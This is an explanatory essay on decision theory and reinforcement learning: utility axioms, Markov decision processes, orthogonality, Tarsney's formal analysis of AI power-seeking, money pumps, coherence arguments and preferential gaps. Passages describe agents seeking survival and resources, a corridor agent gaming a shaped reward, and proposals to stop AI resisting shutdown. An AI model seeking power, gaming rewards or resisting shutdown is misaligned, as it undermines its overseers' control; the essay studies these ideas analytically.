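# Utility functions, reward functions and whether goals can be separated from means

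## How decision theory and reinforcement learning separate goals from means

A utility function assigns a number to every possible outcome so that an agent prefers the option with the higher expected number. Decision theory, the mathematical study of choice, uses utility functions to describe the goals of a person, firm or machine. Reinforcement learning, the branch of artificial intelligence in which a program learns by trial and error, uses a similar function called a reward function, which gives a number at each step of the program's interaction with its surroundings. Both fields represent the goal with one of these functions and represent the means of reaching it (beliefs, predictions and plans) separately.

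Philosophers make a similar distinction between terminal goals, which an agent wants for their own sake, and instrumental goals, which it wants because they lead to something else. A commuter who wants to catch the 8.15 train only to be at work by nine will lose interest in the train if a neighbour offers a lift. Other goals are harder to separate from their means. A climber who wants to be on the summit does not usually want to get there by helicopter. Whether the mathematical division fits the climber as well as the commuter depends on what exactly that division is.

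### Utility from preferences

In the 1940s the mathematician John von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern showed that a person's utility function can be derived from their preferences, provided that the preferences meet four conditions, or axioms. People therefore don't have to find the numbers by introspection. The preferences are between lotteries, where a lottery is any list of outcomes with a probability attached to each. Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2023), in *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, explain the axioms using an apple, a banana and some chocolate as examples.

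Completeness means that for any two lotteries, the agent either prefers one or is indifferent between them, so it cannot simply have no view. Transitivity means that if A is at least as good as B, and B is at least as good as C, then A is at least as good as C, which rules out circular preferences. Independence means that mixing the same third option into two lotteries in the same proportion never changes which one the agent prefers. For example, someone who prefers an apple to a banana must also prefer a coin flip that gives an apple on heads and chocolate on tails to one that gives a banana on heads and chocolate on tails, whatever the chance of heads, as long as it is the same for both coins. Continuity means that if the apple is best, the chocolate worst and the banana in between, then some gamble between the apple and the chocolate is exactly as good as getting the banana for certain.

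By the von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem, an agent's preferences meet all four axioms if and only if there is a function u on outcomes such that the agent weakly prefers lottery L to lottery M exactly when the expected value of u is at least as high under L as under M.

To derive an agent's utilities from its preferences, we can assign an apple a utility of 1 and chocolate a utility of 0. If the agent is indifferent between a sure banana and a gamble with a 60 per cent chance of an apple and a 40 per cent chance of chocolate, the banana has a utility of 0.6. A lottery with a 50 per cent chance of an apple, a 20 per cent chance of a banana and a 30 per cent chance of chocolate then has an expected utility of 0.5 × 1 + 0.2 × 0.6 + 0.3 × 0 = 0.62. This is above the banana's 0.6, so the agent prefers the lottery to a sure banana. By the independence axiom, the agent is indifferent to having the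 banana in the lottery replaced with the equivalent gamble. The choice is then between a 62 per cent chance and a 60 per cent chance of an apple, with chocolate otherwise.

The choice of 1 and 0 at the start was arbitrary. If the apple had been worth 100 and the chocolate 20, the banana would have been worth 68 and the lottery 69.6, and the agent would have made the same choices. Utilities can be given on any scale with any zero point, just as temperatures can be given in Celsius or Fahrenheit. Other changes to the numbers can alter the agent's choices. Squaring the original numbers keeps the three foods in order but lowers the banana to 0.36, so an even gamble between apple and chocolate, worth 0.5, would beat it, although the agent prefers the banana to that gamble. Because the zero point is arbitrary, it is meaningless to call one outcome "twice as good" as another, but ratios of differences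 are meaningful. The step from chocolate to banana is one and a half times the step from banana to apple on either scale.

The theorem is about preferences and does not specify what goes on inside the agent. *Math for AI Safety* (Levine, 2026) therefore describes an agent that meets the axioms as one that behaves as if it were maximising expected utility. The trader with circular preferences illustrates a separate dispute about whether every competent agent has to meet the axioms. The theorem also does not restrict what counts as an outcome, which could be a world state (a full description of the world at one moment) or a history (everything that happened along the way). The climber's case depends on which of these is used.

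### Reward, value and policy

Von Neumann and Morgenstern's agent can decide everything in a single choice between lotteries, but a robot or a chess program chooses repeatedly, and each choice changes what it can do next. The standard model for such a series of choices is the Markov decision process, which consists of a set of states, a set of actions for each state, the probability of each next state given the current state and action, and a reward for each step. "Markov" refers to the assumption that what happens next depends only on the current state and action, so the description of the state has to include anything about the past that still matters.

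A policy is a rule that fixes what the agent does in each state. The agent looks for the policy with the highest expected return, and the return is a weighted sum of rewards,

R₁ + γR₂ + γ²R₃ + …

in which γ, the discount, is a number between 0 and 1. With γ at 0.9, a reward that arrives one step later counts for nine tenths as much. With γ at 0, only the next reward counts.

The value of a state is the return the agent can expect from that state onwards. Value and reward are easy to confuse, and a corridor of four cells keeps them apart. Call the cells A, B, C and D, from left to right. The agent starts in B and moves one cell left or right at each step. Entering A pays 5 and ends the episode. Entering D pays 10 and ends it too. Entering B or C pays nothing. With a discount of 0.9 and the best available policy, the numbers are these:

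| Cell | Reward on entering | Value | Value if a wall stands between C and D |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5 | 0 | 0 |
| B | 0 | 9 | 5 |
| C | 0 | 10 | 4.5 |
| D | 10 | 0 | 0 |

Cell C has the highest value in the corridor, even though entering it gives no reward, because the next step earns 10. Entering D gives the largest reward, but D's value is zero because nothing follows it. From B, a step left earns 5 immediately. A step right earns nothing immediately but leads to C, whose discounted value is 0.9 × 10 = 9, so the agent goes right. This calculation follows the general rule that a state's value is the expected next reward plus the discounted value of the next state.

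The last column best illustrates the separation of goals from means. A wall between C and D leaves the rewards unchanged but changes the values of B and C, and the best policy is now to go left. Rewards specify the goal, while values also depend on facts about the corridor. Being in C was an instrumental goal, and it lapsed when the wall cut C off from D.

In the standard introductory textbook on reinforcement learning, Richard Sutton and Andrew Barto therefore advise designers to use the reward to tell the robot "what you want it to achieve, not how you want it achieved". In their chess example, a designer should reward the program for winning and not for capturing pieces, since a program rewarded for captures may find ways to capture pieces and still lose the game. The same problem can arise in the corridor. Suppose a designer wants the agent to reach D and adds a bonus of 3 for every entry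 into C, because C is on the way. Stepping from C into D still earns 10, but stepping back to B and into C again, forever, has a discounted worth of about 14.2. The agent therefore shuttles between B and C and never reaches D, treating entry into C as a goal rather than a means to one.

This advice rests on a much larger claim, which Sutton named the reward hypothesis. It holds that having any goal or purpose amounts to maximising the expected sum of a single number that the agent receives over time. A discounted sum of rewards gives every history a number, so every reward function yields a utility function on histories. The hypothesis makes the converse claim, that goals of any sort can be expressed as rewards. Bowling and colleagues show that, for rewards that depend only on the current step, this requires one more axiom than von Neumann and Morgenstern's four. A reward function in this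 sense is also part of how a designer sets up a problem. Levine points out that an agent trained on a reward often does not adopt that reward as its own goal, particularly in conditions unlike those of its training.

### Three parts that can change one at a time

The formal picture of an agent has three parts. There is a utility function. There are beliefs, including a model of how actions change the world. And there is a choice rule, which in the standard theory is to pick the policy with the highest expected utility according to those beliefs. Levine writes the rule as

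π* = the policy π that maximises E[u(history)], with histories distributed as the world-model and π predict.

Utility and the world-model are separate parts of this formula. Levine illustrates the difference with a drone that can deliver a pizza or a bomb, depending on its goal. A drone with a harmless goal is also dangerous if its map is wrong. If the map marks a highway as the customer's address, the drone will deliver the pizza into traffic.

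In the corridor, we can change the rewards, the agent's beliefs or its choice rule while holding the other two fixed. If we swap the rewards, so that A gives 10 and D gives 5, the agent in B goes left. With the original rewards, it also goes left if it falsely believes that a wall blocks the way to D. With the original rewards and a correct belief, it still goes left if we give it a cruder choice rule that compares only the next reward on each side, 5 against 0. An observer who sees the agent go left cannot tell which of the three has changed. This is a serious problem for anyone who wants to infer goals from behaviour, as the case of Alice and her vegetables will show, but it doesn't undermine the definition, because the parts are distinct even when changes to them have the same effect.

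Even when the definition of a problem separates goals from means, the agent that solves it may not. Some reinforcement learning programs plan using a model of their surroundings. If the designer moves the reward from D to A and tells the program, it can recompute its values and change course immediately. Other programs have only a table of learned values. If such a program gives C a value of 10, that single number combines the high reward at D with the fact that C is next to D. When the reward moves, the program has to explore the corridor again to learn new values.

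### What rests on the separation

Two prominent claims in arguments about advanced artificial intelligence rely on this picture. The philosopher Nick Bostrom called one of them the orthogonality thesis in *The Superintelligent Will* (2012). It holds, with some caveats, that almost any level of intelligence can be combined with almost any final goal ("final" is his word for terminal). The usual example is a superintelligent machine whose only goal is to make paperclips. The thesis looks nearly obvious in the formal picture, because changing u in the formula while keeping the same world-model and choice rule gives an agent that plans just as well towards a different goal.

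*The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) attacks the thesis on this point, objecting that the paperclip scenario assumes an absolute separation between intelligence and values, when perception, learning and reasoning all evolved. What an organism learns depends on what it needs to survive and flourish, so its intelligence has values built into it. This is a fair description of animals, and the program with only a table of values shows that a machine can be like that too. The objection is weaker against Bostrom, whose claim is about which combinations of intelligence and values are possible rather than which ones evolution has produced, than against anyone who infers that a combination is likely because it is possible.

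The other claim is instrumental convergence. In Bostrom's version, sufficiently intelligent agents with any of a wide range of final goals will pursue similar intermediate goals, because the same things are useful to all of them. The usual examples are staying in existence and acquiring resources and information. The claim makes sense only if goals can be separated from means, since it describes agents with different final goals but similar means.

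The philosopher Christian Tarsney's *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025) makes the claim precise. His agent moves through a finite decision tree. The agent chooses the branch at some points and chance determines it at others, and every path ends in one of a finite number of outcomes. Each strategy gives a lottery over outcomes, so each position in the tree has a set of lotteries that the agent could still bring about. The agent maximises expected utility, and its utility function assigns values only to final outcomes.

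Tarsney represents complete ignorance of what the agent wants by drawing its utility function at random, subject to three conditions. First, the draw must not favour any outcome, so swapping the utilities of two outcomes never changes how probable a utility function is. Second, every region of possible utility functions, however small, must have a positive probability. Third, the probability of drawing an agent that is indifferent between all outcomes must be zero, since such an agent has no goals.

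Tarsney defines power as the ability to bring about a wider range of lotteries. On the simplest reading, one position gives more power than another if it offers every lottery the other offers and at least one more. Suppose that one branch lets the agent choose between tea and coffee, and another lets it choose between tea, coffee and cocoa. If the agent's preferences are random and never tied, each drink has a one in three chance of being its favourite. An agent that likes cocoa best takes the wider branch, while any other agent is indifferent and tosses a coin. So, without knowing what the agent likes, we can predict that it has a two in three chance of taking the wider branch. Tarsney proves more generally that a random agent is always more likely than not to choose the branch that is wider in this sense.

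A stronger result holds if the wider set extends the narrower one in every direction, so that the agent can always shift a little more probability towards whatever it prefers. A random agent then chooses the wider position with probability 1, and will accept a small enough risk of a bad outcome to reach it. Money, energy and computing power come close to widening an agent's options in this way. Survival fits the simpler case, because a destroyed agent has only one lottery left, and a surviving agent could get roughly the same lottery by doing nothing. Free information also fits, because an agent can always ignore what it learns and act as it would have done without it.

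Tarsney responds to the philosopher Gallow's complaint that power can be defined so that its usefulness is a tautology. He grants that his first results are elementary, but they also show that some agents will give something up or take risks for power, which is more than a matter of definition. His own reservations go further. Almost every real choice opens some possibilities and closes others, so neither reading of power applies to it. Comparing sets of options by size alone, whichever outcomes they contain, does not solve this problem. Suppose there are three outcomes, x, y and z. Going up gives them probabilities of 1/2, 1/3 and 1/6. Going down offers a choice between (1/3, 1/2, 1/6) and (1/6, 2/3, 1/6). Going down offers more options, but agents that prefer x to y go up, agents that prefer y to x go down, and the two kinds of agent are equally common.

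No measure of power, however refined, can rank all positions and still predict what a random agent will do. Tarsney's proof compares two options, which are easiest to follow with four outcomes. One option lets the agent strike out an outcome and receive one of the other three at random. The other lets it raise the probability of one outcome to 1/2, leaving 1/6 for each of the rest. An agent that is easy to please, with one outcome worth 0 and three worth 1, expects 1 from striking out the bad outcome and 5/6 from the alternative. An agent that is hard to please, with one outcome worth 1 and three worth 0, expects 1/3 from striking out a bad outcome and 1/2 from the alternative. Which option gives more power therefore depends on which kind of agent is more common, and that is information about goals, which the argument was supposed to do without.

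The argument becomes stronger again when an agent could gain near-total power. An agent that could bring about almost any outcome with near-certainty would do well by almost any utility function, so most agents would find that position attractive unless they already had good prospects or the attempt required great sacrifices. Tarsney thinks instrumental convergence may be rather uninformative when there are many rivals of similar strength and none can hope for such power. He does not defend the orthogonality thesis or claim that the goals of real systems will resemble random draws.

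The assumption in Tarsney's model that matters most for separating goals from means is that utility attaches only to final outcomes. His agent can therefore like or dislike seizing power only because of the outcomes it leads to. Tarsney also considers agents that are averse to the act itself. He concedes that if such aversions can be arbitrarily strong, no instrumental goal is certain to attract every agent. He suspects that his weaker results still hold, because someone who knows nothing about an agent's preferences should consider an intrinsic aversion to power no more likely than an intrinsic attraction to it.

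## A trader with circular preferences, and whether every competent agent has a utility function

Tarsney assumes that his agents maximise expected utility. Many writers on artificial intelligence think an argument can replace this assumption. They hold that an agent whose preferences fit no utility function will, in some situation, pay for something it could have had for free. Philosophers call such a situation a money pump.

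In *Money-Pump Arguments* (2022), the philosopher Johan Gustafsson sets his example of a money pump in a dean's office in 1955. A new recruit holds contract A, a full professorship at $5,000 a year. The dean also has contract B, an associate professorship at $5,500, and contract C, an assistant professorship at $6,000. The recruit prefers A to B and B to C because each step up in rank costs her only $500, but she prefers C to A because C pays $1,000 more. The dean lets her swap contracts for a $20 bribe each time.

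| Swap | She gives up | She receives | Bribe | Paid so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | C | $20 | $20 |
| 2 | C | B | $20 | $40 |
| 3 | B | A | $20 | $60 |

At every swap she prefers the contract she receives to the one she gives up, by enough to cover the bribe. She ends up with her original contract and $60 less, and the dean can repeat the swaps. After 84 rounds she will have paid him $5,040, more than a year's salary. No utility function can describe her preferences, because it would have to assign A a higher number than B, B a higher number than C, and C a higher number than A.

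This version works only on someone who treats each offer as the last. *Money pump arguments assume memoryless agents*, an online post, objects that the victim could look at the whole series of offers before starting. Gustafsson agrees. Suppose the recruit knows that three offers are coming and that a refusal ends the bargaining. She foresees that she would accept the third offer, so accepting the second would leave her with A again, and she prefers C to A. She therefore takes C, refuses B, and ends up $20 poorer with a contract she prefers to the one she had.

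Gustafsson repairs the scheme by having the exploiter ask for money first. The dean offers to leave the recruit alone for $20. If she refuses, he will offer to swap her A for B for free, and if she refuses that, to swap A for C, also for free. She reasons backwards. At the last offer she would take C over A, so at the middle offer she would really be choosing between B and C, and she would take B. Refusing to pay now therefore leads to B, and she prefers A less $20 to B. Her foresight thus leads her to pay, although she could have kept A for nothing by refusing all three offers. Gustafsson extends the scheme until the victim pays more than a million dollars, provided that adding a small sum to every option would not change her preferences.

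### From sure losses to utility functions

Gustafsson concludes that circular preferences are irrational, even if no one is likely to meet such a dean. He also builds money pumps for completeness, transitivity and independence, and something close to one for continuity. These are von Neumann and Morgenstern's four axioms, so anyone who satisfies them has a utility function. But Rabinowicz, in *Levi on Money Pumps and Diachronic Dutch-Book Arguments* (2006), denies that such arguments establish that the axioms are inherently rational. Isaac Levi, whose views he discusses, went further and held that the arguments are invalid when they depend on a series of choices over time.

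Whether or not circular preferences are irrational, writers on artificial intelligence mostly want to predict how machines will behave. In *Coherent decisions imply consistent utilities* (2017), the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky illustrates the money pump with a buyer who pays a penny a round to switch pizza toppings. He calls the buyer's behaviour a dominated strategy, meaning that another strategy would have done strictly better. *Coherence theorems*, an entry in the online reference work Arbital, gives the general claim that an agent whose behaviour fits no consistent ordering of preferences must be following a dominated strategy. A very capable machine would presumably not waste resources in ways that people could spot, so on this argument people should expect it to act as if it maximised expected utility.

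Another of Yudkowsky's examples shows how a goal can give a means its value. Robert runs a hospital with a budget of $100 million and cares only about how many lives he saves. He can buy a dialysis machine that will save three lives for $100,000, or a liver transplant that will save one life for $1 million. If he buys the transplant and turns down the machine, he saves fewer people for ten times the money. To avoid every mistake of this kind, he has to act as if he had put a constant price on a life, say $500,000, and accepted every option that saves lives for less than that, though he may never think of the figure. (Options too large for his remaining budget complicate the rule a little.) Money is only a means for him, but it has a value in lives because he could have spent each dollar on something else.

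The example assumes that Robert wants to save lives. Yudkowsky says that coherence does not determine what anyone should value, or even what kinds of thing they can value.

### Any behaviour maximises some utility function

The AI researcher Rohin Shah shows in *Coherence arguments do not imply goal-directed behavior* that any policy maximises expected utility for some utility function over whole histories. The function assigns 1 to every history in which each action is the one the policy prescribes, and 0 to every other history. An agent that follows the policy is certain to score 1, whatever chance events occur, and no agent can score more. The proof works whether the policy is brilliant, useless or self-defeating.

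A robot that lies on the floor and twitches for ten steps until its battery runs out is a perfect maximiser if we give utility 1 to the history with exactly those ten twitches and 0 to every other history. Shah instead gives 1 for each prescribed action, which works if the robot runs forever or for a fixed time. This can fail when the robot has a battery, because a robot that spent one step plugging itself in and then twitched correctly for a hundred more would beat the original's ten points. Scoring the whole history at once removes the incentive to recharge. If random numbers drive the motors, we can give every history the same utility, so any movement maximises utility.

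The same method works for the recruit. If we assign a utility of 1 to the history in which she pays $60 and gets contract A back, she has obtained exactly what she wanted. *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior* (Grace, 2021) gives a more ordinary example. A traveller who pays to fly to Paris and pays again to fly home has not fallen for a money pump, because she wanted the trip.

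The twitching robot's goals can't be separated from its means, because its utility function is a copy of its policy. No change in its surroundings or beliefs can alter what it ought to do, whereas adding a wall to the corridor changed the best policy there. The robot also has no reason to seek power, because its utility depends on its movements, while Tarsney's agents care only about final outcomes. Shah concludes only that intelligence by itself doesn't make a machine goal-directed. He treats how likely people are to build goal-directed machines as a separate question.

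In 2019 the AI researcher Richard Ngo argued that defining utilities over either world states or histories leads to a problem. If outcomes are world states, the twitching robot's utility function is ruled out, but each action becomes a choice between lotteries over states, and the traveller seems to prefer Paris to home and then home to Paris. Many sensible goals have this problem because they concern stretches of time, such as hearing a whole symphony. If outcomes are histories, every agent passes the test, because an agent produces only one history and nothing in it can contradict a preference for it.

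The philosopher Adrian Piper had already argued that utility maximisation is either vacuous or inconsistent. The recruit's case shows how each problem could arise. If contract A is the same outcome before and after the swaps, her preferences conflict. If "A" and "A after paying $60 in bribes" are different outcomes, the conflict disappears, but anyone could explain away any other conflict in the same way. Gustafsson prevents this by counting outcomes as different only when it is rational to care about the difference, so his argument depends on a prior view about what it is rational to care about.

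Utility functions can still be useful for prediction, despite the charge of vacuity. Ronny Fernandez, in *Comment on Coherence arguments do not imply goal directed behavior*, accepts Shah's argument as technically sound but thinks it misses that anything usefully modelled as a utility maximiser will also seem goal-directed. The corridor shows what "useful" could mean. The very short description "ten for D and five for A", together with the layout and the discount, lets us predict the agent's move from either middle cell, with or without the wall. By contrast, a robot that jerks left or right at each of 100 steps has 2¹⁰⁰ possible sequences of movements. If its sequence has no pattern, a utility function that singles it out has to list all 100 jerks, and anyone who had the list would not need the function. The claim that a machine has a simple utility function over outcomes can therefore be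 false, which makes it worth testing. But simplicity is an extra assumption that the money pump does not support.

### Coherence as a pressure

Grace accepts that any behaviour fits some utility function, but argues that coherence could still make some behaviours much less likely than others, even if it never makes any impossible. She also points out that an agent can look coherent from outside while its preferences conflict. She compares two couples in parked cars. One couple is enjoying a conversation. In the other car, one partner wants to climb a mountain, the other wants to swim in the sea, and neither will give way. A utility function that favours staying parked fits both couples equally well, but the second couple will probably drive off once they settle their argument.

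A software assistant in Grace's essay has the same trouble as the quarrelling couple. It buys its owner a gym membership for $5 a week, upgrades to a $7 membership that adds morning classes, and then accepts a $1 discount for using the gym only in the evenings. It now pays $6 a week without the morning classes that justified the upgrade. Someone could say that it wanted exactly this sequence of purchases. But if it really wants its owner to have a good membership and to keep her money, and weighs these wishes differently each time it compares them, then it has a reason to correct itself. If it doesn't, its makers have a reason to correct it. Competition from less wasteful assistants adds to the pressure to fix the problem.

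Grace expects such corrections to leave an agent close to where it started. If it trades a red ball for anywhere from ten to fifteen blue ones, it will more likely settle on twelve than start wanting to ride dolphins or make one exact sequence of trades. It will also pursue roughly its old goals more forcefully, because it wastes less. Few agents would become like the twitching robot this way, although someone could build one deliberately.

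This seems a better reason than the money pump alone for expecting real machines to have recognisable utility functions. But nobody knows how strong the pressure is. Grace notes that humans are still incoherent after hundreds of thousands of years of it, and that it may not apply to a system that tends to behave in certain ways but has nothing like preferences. Training can add pressure, because developers who grade a program on its results will penalise circular behaviour. This added pressure depends on how developers train programs, which they could change.

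### An agent that cannot rank an egg against an album

The philosopher Elliott Thornley, writing as EJT in *There are no coherence theorems*, argues against the inference without relying on strange utility functions. He reviewed the theorems that other writers cite and found none showing that an agent without a utility function is liable to follow a dominated strategy. The von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem is not about losses. The complete class theorem, which is also often cited, is about dominated strategies, but it assumes that the agent's preferences are complete and transitive.

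Critics commented on the post that coherence theorems obviously exist, despite its title. Thornley answered that he was denying the specific claim that every agent without a utility function will follow a dominated strategy in at least one situation. His counterexample is an agent with incomplete preferences. One critic asked for a realistic example of a powerful and useful system with such preferences. Thornley has since proposed giving AI systems incomplete preferences so that they will not resist being shut down.

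Thornley illustrates incomplete preferences with a Fabergé egg and a long-lost wedding album. Suppose their owner prefers neither to the other. She might be indifferent, as most people are between two pots that each contain $10. They would prefer either pot if it held a dollar more. If adding a dollar to the egg still leaves her without a preference, she is not indifferent but has what philosophers call a preferential gap, which the completeness axiom forbids.

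A dealer might try to exploit the gap. The owner starts with the egg, and the dealer offers her the album for it. She doesn't prefer the egg, so she may agree. He then offers to return the egg in exchange for the album and a dollar. She doesn't prefer the album to the egg less a dollar, so she may agree again. If she does, she has paid a dollar to end up with the same egg she started with.

Thornley's remedy is never to choose an option that you consider worse than one you have already turned down. The owner turned down the egg when she took the album. The egg less a dollar is worse than the egg, so she refuses the dealer's second offer and keeps the album. This violates none of her preferences, because she never preferred the egg less a dollar to the album.

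Thornley proves that the rule never forces such an agent to act against a preference if she knows the offers in advance, can look ahead, and has transitive strict preferences. To force her, the rule would have to forbid the egg minus a dollar and leave her with an album she liked even less. By transitivity, she would also like the album less than the original egg. Both results of trading would then be worse than keeping the egg, and she would have foreseen this and never started trading.

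The recruit can't follow the same rule without acting against one of her preferences. Once she has swapped A for C, the rule forbids her to take B, because she considers B worse than the A she turned down. But she strictly prefers B to C. The case against circular preferences is therefore much stronger than the case against gaps.

Gustafsson already regards the dealer's simple scheme as weak, because the owner might stop after the first swap, and he has a better one. Put in terms of the egg and the album, it takes four offers:

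1. Pay $1 to keep the egg and end the dealing.
2. If she refuses, pay $2 to keep the egg and end the dealing.
3. If she refuses again, swap the egg for the album.
4. If she refuses that too, swap the egg for the album and pay $1.

The owner again reasons backwards. At the fourth offer, she has a gap between the egg and the album less $1, so she might choose either. If she refuses the third offer, she might therefore end up with the album less $1, and she can't end up with anything she prefers to the album, which she would get for free by accepting. So she would accept the third offer. The second offer is then a choice between the egg less $2 and the album. She has a gap between these too, so she might choose either. If she refuses the first offer, she might therefore end up with the egg less $2, and she can't end up with anything she prefers to the egg less $1, which she would get by accepting.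 So she accepts and pays $1, although she could have kept the egg by refusing all four offers.

Thornley's rule also defeats this scheme. If the owner refuses to pay $1, the rule forbids her to pay $2 afterwards. If she then refuses the free album, the rule forbids her to pay a dollar for it. Since she knows she will follow the rule, she can refuse the first offer without risk.

The disagreement is about whether an agent's past refusals should affect its later choices. Gustafsson assumes that only the options still open should matter. By the time the dealer offers the egg back for a dollar, the chance to keep it for free has gone, and Gustafsson treats it as a sunk cost. He also thinks that the defence of agents who stick to a plan has problems once it is spelled out in detail. He may be right about rationality, but Thornley is concerned with what advanced machines will do, and a machine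 can easily keep a list of what it has turned down. If the list protects it from losses and never makes it act against its preferences, its makers have no obvious reason to remove it. Thornley adds that Gustafsson's money pumps for the other three axioms all assume completeness, so they don't apply to an agent with gaps in its preferences either.

An agent with gaps in its preferences can avoid losses and still miss available gains. The AI researcher John Wentworth had earlier suggested that such an agent should trade only for things it strictly prefers. Thornley points out that this agent refuses to swap the egg for the album even when it knows it could then swap the album for the egg plus a dollar. Thornley's own rule does not solve this problem by itself, because an agent that keeps the egg at the outset has not yet turned anything down. The agent also has to compare whole plans in advance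 and discard any plan that another one beats, which is a small addition if it can already look ahead.

Wentworth and his colleague David Lorell later argued that gaps tend to close, because an agent can often do better by all its own standards if it commits in advance to trades across a gap. Suppose the egg's owner judges possessions by their market price and by their meaning to her family, with no fixed rate of exchange between the two. A coin toss will decide which of two offers she gets. On heads, she can give up 1 point of meaning to gain 10 points of price. On tails, she can give up 1 point of price to gain 10 points of meaning. Either trade crosses a gap, so she might refuse whichever she is offered and gain nothing. If she decides before the toss to accept either, she can expect to gain 4.5 points on each standard.

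Yudkowsky's hospital example leads to the same conclusion when Robert cares about children and old people separately. Suppose he gives up eight old people to save two children in one ward, then gives up two children to save four old people in another. Overall, he has lost four old people and saved no additional children. To rule out all such waste, he has to trade the two groups off at a consistent rate.

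When an agent judges plans by two standards and can choose between plans at random, any plan that no other plan beats on both standards maximises some weighted sum of the two. An agent that avoids all waste over a set of choices it can foresee therefore acts as if it had a utility function for those choices. But its preferences do not determine the weights, and it may use different weights for the next set of choices.

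## A parent with one sweet and two children, and outcomes that include how they came about

A mother has one sweet and two children, a girl and a boy. She does not mind which of them gets it, but she would rather toss a coin than hand it to either one. After the toss, she gives the sweet to the winner and will not toss again. The economist Machina used this parent as a counterexample to expected utility theory in *Dynamic Consistency and Non-expected Utility Models of Choice under Uncertainty* (1989). Her preferences break the independence axiom if outcomes record only who has the sweet, but unlike the recruit with circular preferences, she does not seem to be making a mistake.

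Her case comes from an objection to a theorem about society. In 1955 the economist John Harsanyi assumed that each member's preferences and society's own ranking of lotteries all meet von Neumann and Morgenstern's axioms, and that society is indifferent between two lotteries whenever every member is. He proved that society's utility must then be a weighted sum of the members' utilities. In a short comment on Harsanyi's argument, *Cardinal Welfare, Individualistic Ethics, and Interpersonal Comparison of Utility*, Diamond (1967) considered a benefit that only one of two people can have. Their utilities add up to 1 if the first person is certain to get it, and also if a coin toss decides, whichever way it lands. A sum with equal weights therefore cannot favour the toss, although only the toss gives the second person a chance. Diamond accepted the independence axiom for an individual's choices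 but rejected it for society's, because society may also care about how it reaches an outcome.

### Why the toss breaks the independence axiom

Let G stand for "the girl has the sweet" and B for "the boy has the sweet". The conflict takes five steps:

1. The mother is indifferent between G and B.
2. By independence, she stays indifferent if we mix the same third option into each of them in the same proportion. We can use B itself as the third option and mix it in half and half.
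3. Mixing B into G gives an even chance of G or B, which is the coin toss.
4. Mixing B into B gives B for certain.
5. She must therefore be indifferent between tossing the coin and giving the boy the sweet. But she strictly prefers to toss.

If G and B each have a utility of 10, the toss has an expected utility of 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 10 = 10. Changing the 10 to another number would not rank the toss above G or B, because the average of two equal numbers is that same number.

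Under the same description of outcomes, her refusal to toss again also looks inconsistent. Suppose the girl wins the toss. The boy can point out that his mother faces the same choice as before, between giving the girl the sweet and tossing the coin, and that she prefers to toss. If she accepts his argument now, she will have to accept it again after the next toss, and neither child will ever get the sweet. If each toss cost a penny, she would be as easy to exploit as the recruit.

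Machina replied that arguments like the boy's rely on the assumption that only what lies ahead should matter to a choice. In his view, this assumption is the independence axiom applied over time, so it begs the question against anyone who rejects the axiom. The boy has had his chance, even though he lost the toss. *Betweenness Satisfying Preferences* (1990), a paper on the same dispute, describes Machina's argument as "quite compelling". Gustafsson and Thornley disagree about a similar assumption.

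We can also keep the independence axiom and change the outcomes:

| Outcome | Utility |
|---|---|
| The girl has the sweet and the boy never had a chance of it | 10 |
| The boy has the sweet and the girl never had a chance of it | 10 |
| The girl has the sweet after a fair toss | 12 |
| The boy has the sweet after a fair toss | 12 |

The toss is now worth 12, and handing over the sweet without a toss is worth 10. Preferring the toss no longer violates independence, because the toss is a lottery over the last two outcomes rather than a mixture of the first two. The mother also has no reason to toss again, because once the coin has landed for the girl, giving her the sweet is already worth 12.

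This repair creates a problem for applying the von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem, which requires preferences over every lottery formed from the outcomes, including an even gamble between the first two in the table. In that gamble each child has a chance, which contradicts the description of both outcomes. Nobody could offer the mother this gamble, and she may well have no opinion about it. Richard Jeffrey's 1965 version of decision theory avoids the problem by assigning utilities to propositions and leaving impossible ones unranked.

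### The last apple in the bowl

In *Internal Consistency of Choice* (1993), the economist and philosopher Amartya Sen gives an example that doesn't involve chance. A dinner guest takes an apple if the bowl holds two, but takes nothing if it holds only one, because taking the last apple would be rude. A utility function over fruit alone can't explain both choices, because it would have to rank an apple above nothing in the first case and below nothing in the second. Her choices also violate a standard rule of consistency, which says that someone who picks an option from a large menu should still pick it when some of the other options are removed.

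A glutton who wanted as much fruit as possible would be making a mistake by behaving the same way, but the polite guest is not. Sen concludes that nobody can tell whether a set of choices is consistent without knowing something about the person's objectives, values or norms.

In 1997 Sen introduced the terms "culmination outcome" and "comprehensive outcome". The culmination outcome is the final result, in this case that the guest has an apple, which is all that the fruit-only description includes. The comprehensive outcome also covers the process that led to that result, including the act of choosing and the options that were available. "An apple, with another left in the bowl" and "the last apple" are different comprehensive outcomes, so the guest can prefer the first to taking nothing, and taking nothing to the second, without contradicting herself.

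Another of Sen's examples is a garden party with one especially comfortable chair. A guest would be delighted if the host led him to it, but he would not rush to take it himself. He would end up in the same chair either way, but he minds being the one who chose it. Many people think about serious wrongs in a similar way.

### Refusing to kill one person to prevent five killings

Suppose five murderers will each kill an innocent person unless a woman kills one other innocent person. She refuses. If we describe outcomes only by the number of killings, her choice leads to five instead of one, so she seems to prefer more killings to fewer. The philosopher Robert Nozick argued that rights should be treated as side constraints rather than as quantities to maximise. On his view, they limit what each person may do in pursuit of any goal, including reducing violations of rights.

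Consequentialism is the view that an act is right if and only if it has the best available outcome. Some philosophers think they can "consequentialise" views that look incompatible with it, such as Nozick's side constraints. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, this means constructing a ranking of outcomes that, combined with consequentialism, gives the same verdicts as the original view. They find whatever feature of an act that view treats as important and include it in the outcome.

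For the woman who refuses, it is not enough to write in that killing is very bad, since five killings would then be five times as bad. The ranking has to treat her own killings differently from other people's. It also has to distinguish between times. Suppose she knows that she will kill five people next year unless she kills one today. Most defenders of side constraints would still forbid her to kill today, although this means that she will commit more killings over her lifetime. The following weights give the required verdicts:

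| Killing | Weight in her ranking today |
|---|---|
| One that she commits today | −100 |
| One that she commits later | −10 |
| One that someone else commits | −1 |

Killing one person to stop the five murderers scores −100 and refusing scores −5, so she refuses. Killing one person today to avoid killing five next year scores −100 and refusing scores −50, so she refuses again. Another person in her place would rank outcomes in the same pattern, but centred on himself.

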